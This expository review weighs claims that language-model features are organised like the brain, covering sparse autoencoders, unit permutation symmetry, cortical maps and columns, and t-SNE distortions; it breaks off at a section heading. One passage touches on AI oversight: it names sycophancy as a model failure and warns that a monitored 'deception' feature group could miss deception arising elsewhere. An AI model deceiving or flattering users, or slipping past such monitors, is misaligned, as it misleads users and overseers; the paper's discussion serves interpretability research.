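# Evidence for brain-like organisation in the features of AI models

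## What is claimed when a model is said to be organised like a brain

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple units with adjustable connections, an idea that came from nerve cells. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces it to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't. Today's networks learn their connections from data. Nobody designs their inner arrangement, so researchers have to examine a trained network to find out how it is arranged, and some report that the arrangement resembles that of the human brain.

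Three recent papers make such claims about large language models, networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's internal features for code and mathematics sit together in a "lobe", which it likened to the functional lobes seen in brain scans. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorted a model's features into 270 "parcels", a brain-mapping term, and used them to help predict activity in human cortex. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) concluded that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depend on four largely separate groups of neurons in a model, mirroring four networks in the human brain.

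These are different claims about different objects, and it takes some vocabulary from both fields to see how different.

### The cortex and the scanner

The cerebral cortex is a sheet that forms the outer layer of the brain. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports that the cortex of one hemisphere is 2 to 4 millimetres thick and has a surface area of about 940 square centimetres, or one and a half pages of A4, with more than half of it hidden in folds. Every cortical neuron therefore has a position on the sheet and neighbours around it.

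A region is a patch of cortex that differs from the patches around it in its tissue, connections or responses. Glasser and colleagues drew one of the standard maps in 2016. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* recounts that they put borders where thickness, connectivity, function or the amount of myelin (the fatty insulation of nerve fibres) changes sharply, and found 180 regions per hemisphere, 97 of them new. A network is a set of regions that work together but need not be adjacent. The language network, for instance, has parts in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. The atlas in *Cortico-subcortical converging organization at rest* groups 400 small parcels of cortex into seven networks. The number of regions or networks depends on what the mapmakers measured and how fine a map they wanted. In anatomy, a lobe is a larger territory, such as the frontal lobe,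 that holds regions with many different functions, so a "lobe" devoted to mathematics and code is a loose use of the word.

Much of the human data in this literature comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active neurons draw in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the resulting change in the blood's magnetic properties. Each measurement covers one voxel, a box of tissue a few millimetres across. *The elephant brain in numbers* puts about 80,000 neurons under each square millimetre of human cortex, so a voxel 3 millimetres wide that spans the full thickness of the cortex pools some 700,000 of them. The signal peaks four to six seconds after the activity and, according to *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, mainly reflects the input that neurons receive rather than their own firing. Studies that use fMRI therefore compare models with a blurred signal from many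 neurons rather than with individual neurons.

### Units, features and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number per token, called its activation. For each token, the activations of a layer's $n$ units give the coordinates of a point in a space with $n$ axes, one per unit. This space is called the layer's activation space. It often has thousands of axes, but distances and angles work as they do in three dimensions.

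Single units are often hard to interpret, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, directions in activation space that stand for something recognisable, such as computer code. Li and colleagues spell out the working assumption: an activation vector $x$ is a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by the strength with which that feature is present. The usual tool for finding the directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns $x$ into a long list of strengths $f$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of $x$ from the list:

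$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, and training adjusts encoder and decoder to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The squared difference penalises a poor copy. The expression $\lVert f \rVert_0$ counts the features in use, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, which the autoencoder adds to its copy when the feature fires. The autoencoder behind the lobe claim had a dictionary of about 16,000 features, of which 41 fired on an average token.

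A feature is something a second network extracts, not a unit, and a dictionary of a different size would yield somewhat different features. The lobe and the parcels are groups of features, whereas Han and colleagues' four groups consist of units.

The common measure of closeness between two features is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

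It is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites, and if both vectors have length one it is simply their dot product. Intuition from three dimensions misleads here. In a space of 2,000 axes, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 0.02 either side of zero, so a cosine of 0.2, which sounds feeble, is far more than chance would give. (Random directions are a low bar, though, since real features don't spread evenly.)

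### Three things called "space"

The word "spatial" does a lot of work in this literature, and it covers at least three kinds of position.

Position in the cortex is a location in tissue, measured in millimetres. It has physical consequences because neurons that are closer together need shorter connections.

In activation space, two features are "near" each other when the angle between their directions is small. A feature's direction usually involves many units, so the feature has no location in the network more specific than its layer. Brains also have an activation space, with one axis per neuron, and *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) analyses neural codes this way. One set of brain recordings can therefore yield both a map of where the neurons are and a description of how similar the brain's responses to different stimuli are, and the two need not resemble each other.

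In a plot, a position is a pair of coordinates on the page. An algorithm such as t-SNE computes these coordinates by reducing thousands of dimensions to two while keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. Two dimensions can't preserve all the original distances, so the plot distorts some of them.

Li and colleagues drew their lobes in a t-SNE plot, tested them on the decoder directions and named them after parts of the brain. They called their analogies "playful" and "not meant to be precise". The test used the angles between these directions. It could not have used locations in the network, because the units of a standard language model don't have locations.

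### Why a unit has no location

Take a simple layer. Unit $j$ multiplies the inputs $x$ by its incoming weights $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$, applies a fixed function $\sigma$ and passes the result on through its outgoing weights $a_j$. What the next stage receives is

$$\sum_j a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

The order of the terms in this sum doesn't matter, so if units 5 and 900 swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the network gives the same output for every input. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes it out in the form above.

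The same holds for the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, as Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, set out. A transformer's feed-forward layer computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the incoming and outgoing weights. Let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles the units into any new order. Replace $W_1$ by $PW_1$, $b_1$ by $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^{\mathsf T}$. Since $\phi$ acts on each unit separately, shuffling before it or after it makes no difference, and $P^{\mathsf T}P$ cancels out:

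$$W_2P^{\mathsf T}\phi(PW_1x + Pb_1) + b_2 = W_2P^{\mathsf T}P\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$$

Attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, add their outputs together, so they can also be reordered without changing the result. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Once the model's normalisation steps are in a suitable form, one can rotate all of the stream's axes together, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. The rotation blends the old units into new ones but preserves every angle between features. Cosines between features can therefore tell us about the model itself, while the position of units next to one another reflects only how the file was stored.

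Layers run in a fixed sequence, so a unit in a language model can really be "early" or "late", but it has no comparable position within its layer. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, wanted a language model with a cortex-like layout, so they had to supply the layout themselves. They gave each of a layer's 784 units a place on a 28-by-28 grid and added a penalty during training that pushed neighbours to respond alike. Without such a penalty, the units could be rearranged on the grid in any way without changing what the model computes. Rathi and colleagues write that spatial arrangement is "entirely lacking from today's language models".

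### Six claims

Researchers have no agreed test for "brain-like". Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) complain in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that the field that compares AI models with brains has never set clear criteria for it. In practice the word covers at least six claims, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. *Related features lie near each other.* Features that fire on the same kinds of text point in similar directions. This concerns the model alone, and no brain data enter into it. Showing it takes a measure of closeness and a null model, meaning comparison data that keep the incidental properties of the features but lack the structure in question.
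2. *The two geometries match.* Inputs that evoke similar responses in the model also evoke similar responses in the brain. The evidence is the pattern of distances or angles among responses (the representational geometry), computed for both systems on the same inputs. Even a perfect match leaves open what single neurons do, because, as *Neural tuning and representational geometry* explains, many different sets of neurons can produce the same geometry.
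3. *Model activations predict brain responses.* Researchers fit a regression, called an encoding model, from activations to the signal in each voxel and score it on data it has not seen. A good score means little until it beats the scores of duller predictors, such as word frequency or the timing of the words.
4. *Tasks divide among units as they divide among brain networks.* Here the evidence is ablation: remove or replace the activity of chosen units and see which tasks the model can no longer do. The claim also needs brain data on which of those tasks share a network in people.
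5. *The spatial layout matches.* Neighbouring units respond alike, and the patches they form resemble patches of cortex. A standard transformer cannot meet this claim or fail it, as it has no layout to compare. Only models whose designers impose one are candidates, such as Rathi and colleagues' model or *Topoformer* (2025), a transformer with built-in spatial constraints.
6. *The mechanism is the same.* Model and brain reach their results by the same steps. Two programs can sort a list into the same order, one by swapping neighbours and the other by splitting and merging, and their output won't tell anyone which is which. Evidence has to come from the intermediate steps, ideally from interfering with them in both systems, and in a human brain that is rarely possible.

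These claims are listed in order of ambition, but a more ambitious claim does not necessarily include the less ambitious ones. A model may predict voxels well even though its geometry differs from the brain's, because the regression can stretch some directions of activation space and ignore others. A model with a perfectly cortical layout might still compute by other means. Similarly, in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) separates evidence of prediction, relations across brain sites, dependence on a particular mechanism, and closeness to the agreement between one brain measurement and another, and argues that none of these can stand in for another. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) also states that "predictive abstraction can hold independently of mechanistic truth."

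The word "alignment" adds to the confusion because many papers use it for any match between model and brain, while in AI safety it means that a system pursues what its makers intend. Jia reserves "alignment" for matches that pass all the stricter tests and calls the rest "correspondence". "Brain correspondence" is the safer name for any measured statistical match because it leaves open what produced the match.

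By this list, the code-and-mathematics lobe is a case of related features lying near each other, described by analogy with the brain. The parcels begin as groups of features with similar responses, and Sun and colleagues add a claim about prediction, "without implying biological equivalence". Han and colleagues make the claim about the division of tasks. None of the three reports shows that a model shares the cortex's layout or its mechanism, though readers could get that impression from the words "lobe", "parcel" and "network".

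Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, have practical reasons to care whether a model really divides into functions. If it does, they can watch a few hundred groups instead of many thousands of features, and edit one function without damaging the rest. Sun and colleagues already use their parcels to detect and reduce failures such as hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This use requires the division to be real, though not brain-like, and the tools can produce convincing divisions where there are none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found "responsive" brain regions using the standard analyses of the time. The paper warns that sparse autoencoders and several other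 interpretability methods can also give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. An engineer who trusted a false division might monitor a "deception" group while features outside it produced the deception.

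## How the cortex lays out its maps, and whether the layout matters

Researchers can measure a cortical neuron's position and what it responds to independently, and they often find that neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. Neuroscientists call this layout a topographic map, and it is probably what most readers picture when they hear that a model has "lobes".

### The maps and how researchers found them

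The most thoroughly studied maps are visual. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and neighbouring places in V1 respond to neighbouring places in the visual field. *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* reports this arrangement, called retinotopy, in every mammal studied. To measure it with fMRI, researchers have a person or a trained monkey stare at a fixed dot while a ring slowly widens around the dot or a wedge sweeps round it like a clock hand. The time at which a voxel's signal peaks shows which part of the visual field it responds to. *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2017) used retinotopic mapping to trace 19 visual areas in macaque monkeys.

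Hearing and touch have maps too. The auditory cortex is ordered by pitch (tonotopy). When researchers play pure tones, the frequency that each recording site is most sensitive to rises steadily along the cortical sheet. The body map became famous through the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who in the 1930s touched an electrode to the exposed cortex of awake patients and recorded what they felt or which muscle moved. Neighbouring sites mostly corresponded to neighbouring parts of the body, and the hands and lips had disproportionately large areas.

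V1 has finer maps inside its retinotopic one. Most of its neurons respond best to an edge at a particular angle, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered in cats from 1959 onwards by advancing a fine electrode through the tissue. When the electrode went straight down, successive cells preferred the same angle, and when it went in at a slant, the preferred angle changed in small steps. They called a vertical stack of cells with the same preference a column, a term that Vernon Mountcastle had introduced for the touch cortex of the cat. Da Costa and Martin (2010) give Hubel and Wiesel's size estimates for the cat: 0.1 millimetres for an orientation column, and 0.5 for an ocular dominance column, whose cells respond more strongly to one eye. They add that Hubel and Wiesel didn't count the retinotopic map itself as a system of columns, because it is continuous, and a column was supposed to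 be a discrete group of cells separated from its neighbours by a border. Evidence for a smooth map is therefore not evidence for discrete columns, or vice versa.

Optical imaging, which films tiny changes in the light that active cortex reflects, later showed whole patches of the orientation map at once. At certain points all the preferred angles meet, arranged like the spokes of a wheel, and these points are called pinwheels. In 2010 Matthias Kaschube and colleagues compared their density across species. Since some animals have coarser maps than others, the comparison uses a scaled density,

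$$\rho = \hat\rho\,\Lambda^2$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the number of pinwheels per square millimetre and $\Lambda$ is the spacing between columns that prefer the same angle. Models of how the map forms predict a value close to π. *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture* recounts that tree shrews, galagos (small primates) and ferrets turned out virtually identical on this measure, and argues that the design probably arose independently in separate lineages. Cats come out at 3.09. The tammar wallaby, a marsupial, has a somewhat lower value of 2.62, give or take 0.40, according to *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* (2022).

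Further along the visual pathway, some patches respond mainly to one category of thing. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues described the best-known one in 1997. They scanned people looking at faces and at common objects, and found a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe, now called the fusiform face area, that responded more strongly to faces. Such patches count as layout because they sit in much the same place from one person to the next, even if nothing changes smoothly across them.

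### Short wires

The leading explanation for why the cortex keeps similar neurons together is that it saves wiring. *Maps in the Brain* (Chklovskii and Koulakov, 2004) argues for this with a thought experiment. If the neurons in a mapped area were scrambled, but every connection stretched to keep joining the same two cells, the circuit would be unchanged and every neuron would respond as before. Reordering the units of a transformer leaves its output unchanged for the same reason. Only the length of the wiring would differ, and in a brain wiring takes up space, uses energy and delays signals. Among layouts that work equally well, evolution should therefore favour the one with the shortest connections.

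A small example gives a sense of the saving. Eight neurons, A to H, form a chain in which each connects to the next, which makes seven connections. Set them in a row in alphabetical order, one unit apart, and the chain uses seven units of wire. Now rearrange them as D A C F B G H E and keep the same connections. From A–B to G–H, the lengths become

$$3 + 2 + 2 + 7 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 21$$

The shuffled circuit has the same connections but uses three times as much wire. This increase is typical, because two places picked at random in a row of $n$ are $(n+1)/3$ units apart on average, which is three units when $n$ is 8. In a row of 1,000 neurons, shuffling would lengthen the wire more than 300-fold. On a two-dimensional sheet, the increase grows more slowly with the number of neurons.

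The chain is an easy case because connected neurons can all be neighbours. Chklovskii and Koulakov's own example is less obvious. It has two kinds of neuron, one driven mainly by the left eye and the other by the right, and every neuron needs eight connections. If the neurons sit one unit apart on a square grid, the least wire needed per neuron is as follows.

| Connections each neuron needs | Checkerboard of the two kinds | Stripes two neurons wide |
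|---|---|---|
| 4 to the same eye, 4 to the other | 9.66 | 10.24 |
| 5 to the same eye, 3 to the other | 10.66 | 9.66 |

If each neuron connects equally to neurons of both eyes, a checkerboard needs the least wiring, because a neuron's eight nearest neighbours include four of each kind. If just one of those connections shifts to the same eye, stripes need less. Grouping similar neurons therefore saves wiring only when they mostly connect to each other, so Chklovskii and Koulakov also use maps to infer which neurons are likely to connect. Their theory also predicts that where one eye drives fewer than 40 percent of the neurons, stripes should break up into patches, and in macaques the change occurs at about that point.

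The same reasoning may explain why the cortex has separate areas. Primates have almost 30 visual areas. Chklovskii and Koulakov credit Mitchison with calculating that finely mixing the neurons of V1 with those of the next area, V2, while keeping every connection, would take more wiring. Neurons in each area connect mostly with each other, and mixing would move them further apart.

Chklovskii and Koulakov don't claim that the brain's wiring is optimal. Animals inherit features from ancestors with other needs, and shorter wiring is only one of several things that evolution favours. Their thought experiment of a scrambled cortex is also idealised. Longer fibres deliver signals later and weaker unless they are thicker, and thicker fibres push everything else further apart. The thought experiment also leaves out chemical messengers that diffuse through tissue and act on whatever is nearby. Position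 could affect a real circuit in both these ways, even though the wiring diagram doesn't show it.

### How a map gets built

Wiring economy is a reason for the cortex to have maps, but it doesn't explain how they develop. *Topographic organization across foveal visual areas in macaques* (2024) describes one proposal, the "two-seeds theory". Early in development, either gradients of chemicals on cell surfaces or the pattern of incoming fibres sets up maps in V1 and in MT, an area that processes motion. The neighbouring areas then organise themselves around these two, with the constraints that adjacent columns must respond to overlapping parts of the visual field and that a map may not double back within an area. Neural activity fine-tunes the maps after birth. According to the paper, V1 and MT are probably not enough to account for all the later maps.

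Some of the activity starts before the animal can see. Waves of spontaneous firing travel across the retina, and since a wave reaches neighbouring cells at nearly the same time, cells that fire together are likely to be neighbours. A growing brain can use this timing to arrange its inputs by their position on the retina. *Modeling the Minimal Newborn's Intersubjective Mind* mentions a proposal that this happens in the superior colliculus, a visual structure below the cortex.

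Arcaro and Livingstone looked for early maps in two macaques, scanned at 10 and 18 days old. Pictures evoked almost no fMRI response in the cortex at that age, so the researchers used the signal's fluctuations at rest. They divided V1 into eight bands by distance from the centre of gaze, then assigned each visual voxel outside V1 to the distance at which its correlation with V1 was highest. When the monkeys were more than a year and a half old and could hold their gaze, the researchers mapped them in the usual way. The infant map differed from the later one by an average of 2.2 degrees of visual angle, which is a coarse match because the V1 bands covered only the central 10 degrees. Some of the error comes from the correlation method, which was still off by 1.4 degrees when the animals were about three.

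There was an obvious way for this result to be false. An fMRI signal spreads into neighbouring tissue, so adjacent voxels look alike whatever the neurons in them do, and smoothness of that kind could pass for a map. Arcaro and Livingstone therefore compared areas in opposite hemispheres, where the blur can't reach, and also ran simulated data with about the natural smoothness of fMRI through the same analysis. The real correlations of V1 with V2 and V3 were about two and five times as strong as blur alone would produce. (The monkeys had already been seeing for ten days or more, so "at birth" in the title is a slight stretch.)

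Face patches came much later, at about 200 days. The area where the middle face patch would form already had a bias towards the centre of gaze, where a face usually falls when a monkey looks at it. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024) draws on studies that controlled what young animals saw, and concludes more generally that experience produces the patches but can't explain why they form in the same places in every member of a species. Even stimuli that never occur in nature get a consistent location if the animal sees them enough. On this account, an earlier map sets the location of each patch, which experience then tunes to particular stimuli.

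### Tuned neurons without a map

Rodents are evidence that sharp tuning does not depend on an orderly layout. Gonzalo Cogno and Mato (2015), in *Orientation selectivity in a model of primary visual cortex*, note that V1 neurons prefer particular angles in every mammal examined, including mice, rats and squirrels, which have no orientation map. Neighbouring cells in these animals prefer different angles, an arrangement known as salt and pepper. Kenichi Ohki and colleagues imaged this arrangement cell by cell in rats in 2005, using a dye that brightens when a neuron fires.

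Differently tuned neurons in the mouse visual cortex are not mixed completely at random. In *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016) measured how mouse neurons respond to combinations of edge angle and fineness of pattern, and found that neurons closer together tend to have more similar tuning. The effect was weak but statistically significant, and they describe the layout as resembling a degraded version of the one in higher mammals. Mice also have a retinotopic map. The rodent evidence therefore shows that neurons can be sharply tuned to a feature without an orderly map of that feature, but not that a cortex can do without any layout.

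Researchers disagree about why only some species have orderly orientation maps. Chklovskii and Koulakov predict that rodent neurons are less biased towards partners with the same preferred angle than neurons in species with orderly maps. Song, Jang and Paik (2019), in *Development of periodic and salt-and-pepper orientation maps from a common retinal origin*, propose that the sizes of the retina and V1 are enough to determine which layout a species has. Weigand and Cuntz (2018), in *Optimal wiring imposes fixed cortical hypercolumn sizes*, count about 30,000 neurons per pinwheel across species and find no orderly columns in animals that would have fewer than about 300 pinwheels, which puts the threshold at around nine million neurons. SUNY Optometry's *How brains form visual maps* reports a theory that the differences come from how densely an animal samples visual space. If size or sampling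 is the cause, we can infer little about how V1 analyses edges from whether it has an orientation map.

### The dispute over columns

In a 2005 review marking fifty years of research on the cortical column, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function" (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*).

Much of their case rests on comparisons between animals, which *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (Haueis and Margulies, 2026) summarises. About 30 percent of the squirrel monkeys examined had no ocular dominance columns. Others had them in only part of V1, with no apparent harm to their vision. Barrels, the clusters of touch neurons that each serve one whisker in some rodents, occur just as erratically. Cats, raccoons and beavers have whiskers but no barrels, while guinea pigs have barrels but don't sweep their whiskers to feel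 things. Squirrel monkeys are the most useful case because the comparison stays within one species. Adams and Horton (2006) treated them as a natural experiment and recorded from nine animals. The title of their paper, *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, indicates that cells driven by a single eye can exist where the columns don't.

Dale Purves and colleagues had offered an explanation of cortical columns that doesn't require them to have a purpose. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes their view that columns arise as "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation".

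Defenders of the column have several replies. János Szentágothai held that modules are useful to the brain's operation. *Columnar connectome* points out that the tens of thousands of neurons in a column share a preference, so one stimulus can make them all respond coherently. Others suspect that keeping the two eyes' inputs apart helps binocular vision, but *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* says that nobody has demonstrated this, and that a direct test is hard because mutations that disrupt columns tend to disrupt other wiring as well. A shared preference is also weak evidence that columns have a function, since neurons with the same preference in a salt-and-pepper layout could pool their signals over slightly longer wires.

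The wiring account gives columns no part in the computation, though it is sometimes taken as a defence of them. Chklovskii and Koulakov hold the circuit fixed and consider only how much wiring it needs. Their view is compatible with Horton and Adams's, as long as "function" means a contribution to what the animal sees. Squirrel monkeys are still awkward for the wiring account, because some have columns and others don't. If columns save wire, animals of one species should mostly be alike in whether they have them, unless their connections differ.

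Researchers still disagree about whether the column is the basic functional unit of the cortex. *From Brain Lobes to Neurons* (2025), which presents a 3D animation of the brain, describes it as one. Haueis and Margulies want neuroscientists to stop using the concept that way, though they accept that columns exist and are worth studying for other reasons. Besides the variation between animals, they point to areas whose responses aren't columnar, such as the auditory cortex, where maps often occupy only some of the layers. They also note that stained tissue shows no borders between columns. In the cat data they cite, 90 percent of a neuron's synapses lie more than 100 micrometres away, well outside its own "minicolumn", the narrow strand of cells that Mountcastle later proposed as the smallest unit.

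One candidate to replace the column is the "canonical microcircuit", a recurring pattern of connections among types of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Researchers have not settled whether it holds across all mammals. Unlike a column, the microcircuit could in principle be shared by an artificial network without any layout, because its diagram specifies no size or borders.

### What a model would need

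Cortical maps are well established, but what they do is disputed. The evidence for them comes from measuring where neurons are and, separately, what they respond to. What neurons respond to changes smoothly with their position, although this is largely not true of orientation tuning in rodents. Ringach and colleagues test for a map by plotting the similarity of two neurons' tuning against the distance between them. A map appears as a downward slope, and shuffling the positions while leaving the tuning unchanged should remove it.

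Measuring both the activity and the location of brain areas also shows where the two disagree. When Arcaro and Livingstone grouped the visual areas of their infant monkeys by correlated activity, MT was grouped with the areas of the upper (dorsal) pathway, although it lies in the temporal lobe beside areas of the lower (ventral) pathway. Activity alone would not have shown that MT is located away from the rest of its group.

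For a model to have an analogue of a cortical map, each unit needs a position that doesn't come from its responses. If an algorithm arranges units or features by similarity, neighbours will be similar by construction. Position must also affect the network, through a penalty on distance or a limit on which units can connect. Finally, tuning must vary more smoothly with position than it does when the positions are shuffled. Networks trained with a spatial penalty can meet these conditions. Convolutional networks, an older design for processing images, meet them for retinotopy, but only because their designers wired each unit to one part of the image.

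A standard language model has no spatial layout to test, but it might still compute as a brain does. A mouse's visual cortex, for example, detects edges without an orderly orientation map.

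## How two-dimensional pictures and principal components can create structure

A language model's features have no inherent position in two dimensions, so the plotting method determines which ones appear side by side. Li and colleagues plotted their code-and-mathematics lobe with t-SNE. UMAP, a closely related method, is also common for such pictures, and neuroscientists also use an older method, principal component analysis. All three can produce clusters, gaps or curves that the data don't contain, and the mathematics shows when to expect them.

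### How t-SNE places its points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It takes $n$ points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in a high-dimensional space and searches for $n$ points $y_1,\dots,y_n$ in two dimensions. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) sets out the steps.

The algorithm begins by turning distances into probabilities. The probability that point $i$ has point $j$ as a neighbour is

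$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Close points get high probabilities and distant ones get probabilities near zero. The width $\sigma_i$ determines which points count as close, and it differs from point to point. The user picks a number called the perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of that point's probabilities equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. If a point's probability were spread equally over 30 others, the entropy would be $\log_2 30$, so the perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours each point has. Adding the two probabilities for each pair, one in each direction, and dividing by $2n$ gives a single number per pair, $p_{ij}$, and these numbers sum to 1.

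Pairs on the page get probabilities too, from a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve has a long tail, so moderately distant points can sit much further apart on the page than in the data. The page needs this because it has much less room. From some starting layout, the algorithm then moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

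$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

True neighbours placed far apart have a large $p_{ij}$ and a small $q_{ij}$, which adds a lot to this sum. If a pair's $p_{ij}$ is close to zero, its term is close to zero wherever the two points lie. Such pairs affect the layout only through the denominator of $q$, which pushes all points apart.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) has the same overall design as t-SNE but doesn't make its similarities sum to 1 over all pairs. It also saves time by negative sampling, which means that at each step it pushes a point away from a few others picked at random instead of from all of them (*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*). The most visible difference is that UMAP's clusters are denser, with more white space between them. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global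 data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, note that t-SNE gives pictures very similar to UMAP's if one multiplies its attractive forces by a constant.

### What a plot can and cannot keep

These formulas determine much of what a reader can infer from a t-SNE plot. The plot is most likely to preserve nearness, because the loss mostly concerns near neighbours. It does not preserve cluster size or density. If one group is twice as spread out as another, doubling $\sigma_i$ for its members gives them the same probabilities, so the two groups appear about equally large. The distance between two clusters means little, because nearly all the pairs of points that span them have a $p_{ij}$ close to zero. A wide white gap in the plot also does not show that the data have a gap of that width.

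Some distortion is unavoidable whatever the algorithm. In a plane, three points can all be equally far apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four cannot. If A, B and C are all at distance 1 from each other, the only other point at distance 1 from both A and B is $\sqrt{3}$ away from C. The best compromise is a square, whose diagonals are 41 percent longer than its sides.

With more points the compromise gets worse. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between any two of $n$ points on the page and $D$ the largest, and draw a disc of radius $d/2$ around each point. The discs don't overlap, and together they fit into a region no more than $D+d$ across. Their total area is $n\pi d^2/4$, and a region of that width has an area of at most $\pi(D+d)^2/4$, so

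$$\frac{D}{d} \geq \sqrt{n}-1$$

Suppose that 16,000 feature directions of length one, about as many as in the dictionary behind the lobe claim, all have cosines between −0.1 and 0.1 with one another. The squared distance between two of them is $2-2\cos(d_i,d_j)$, so the largest distance exceeds the smallest by only about 11 percent. In a two-dimensional plot of that many points, the largest distance must be at least 125 times the smallest. Real features include some much closer pairs, which a plot may well show as close. But wherever many features are nearly perpendicular to one another, some must appear side by side and others at opposite edges of the plot, with little basis in the data for which go where.

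A defender of these plots could give up on distances and ask only that neighbours stay closer together than non-neighbours. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove that even this is usually impossible. For the overwhelming majority of possible neighbour networks on $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed grows with $\log n$, and two or three won't do. (The result counts all networks equally, and real data are more orderly than a typical network. Chains and rings, for example, fit into a plane without trouble.)

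### Clusters stronger than the data

These limits apply to every flat picture. Bergam and colleagues identified a more specific problem with t-SNE. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance in the data does not change the plot. It multiplies each exponential in the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$ by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same.

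t-SNE can show clear clusters in data that are barely clustered. Suppose two groups of points have distances of 1 within a group and 3 between groups. A common measure of separation is the silhouette score, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. Here the score is 0.67. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes the squared distances from 1 and 9 to 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and 10.4. The score falls to 0.04, but t-SNE gives exactly the same picture of two groups. Bergam and colleagues prove that even a perfectly clustered plot is compatible with data whose silhouette score is arbitrarily close to zero. They also built such an "impostor" for a real set of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was nearly impossible to tell apart from the plot of the real data.

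The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbour as before. In this case, the plot therefore shows a grouping that exists in the data, though it greatly exaggerates how strong it is. But when all distances are nearly equal, tiny differences between them can greatly change the plot. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by no more than 1 percent, and got very different plots depending on which changes they made. UMAP was just as unstable on the same data.

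A single point can also distort a t-SNE plot. In one experiment, t-SNE showed 400 points from two overlapping clouds in 2,000 dimensions as two clusters. Adding one point at the overall mean removed the clusters, because in so many dimensions the mean is the nearest neighbour of almost every point. t-SNE can also hide outliers. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, it mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, whereas principal component analysis kept most of them apart.

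t-SNE does find strong clusters when they exist. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that it recovers groups that are well separated in the data. The guarantee runs from data to plot, and someone who looks at a plot needs it to run the other way.

### The elephant in single-cell biology

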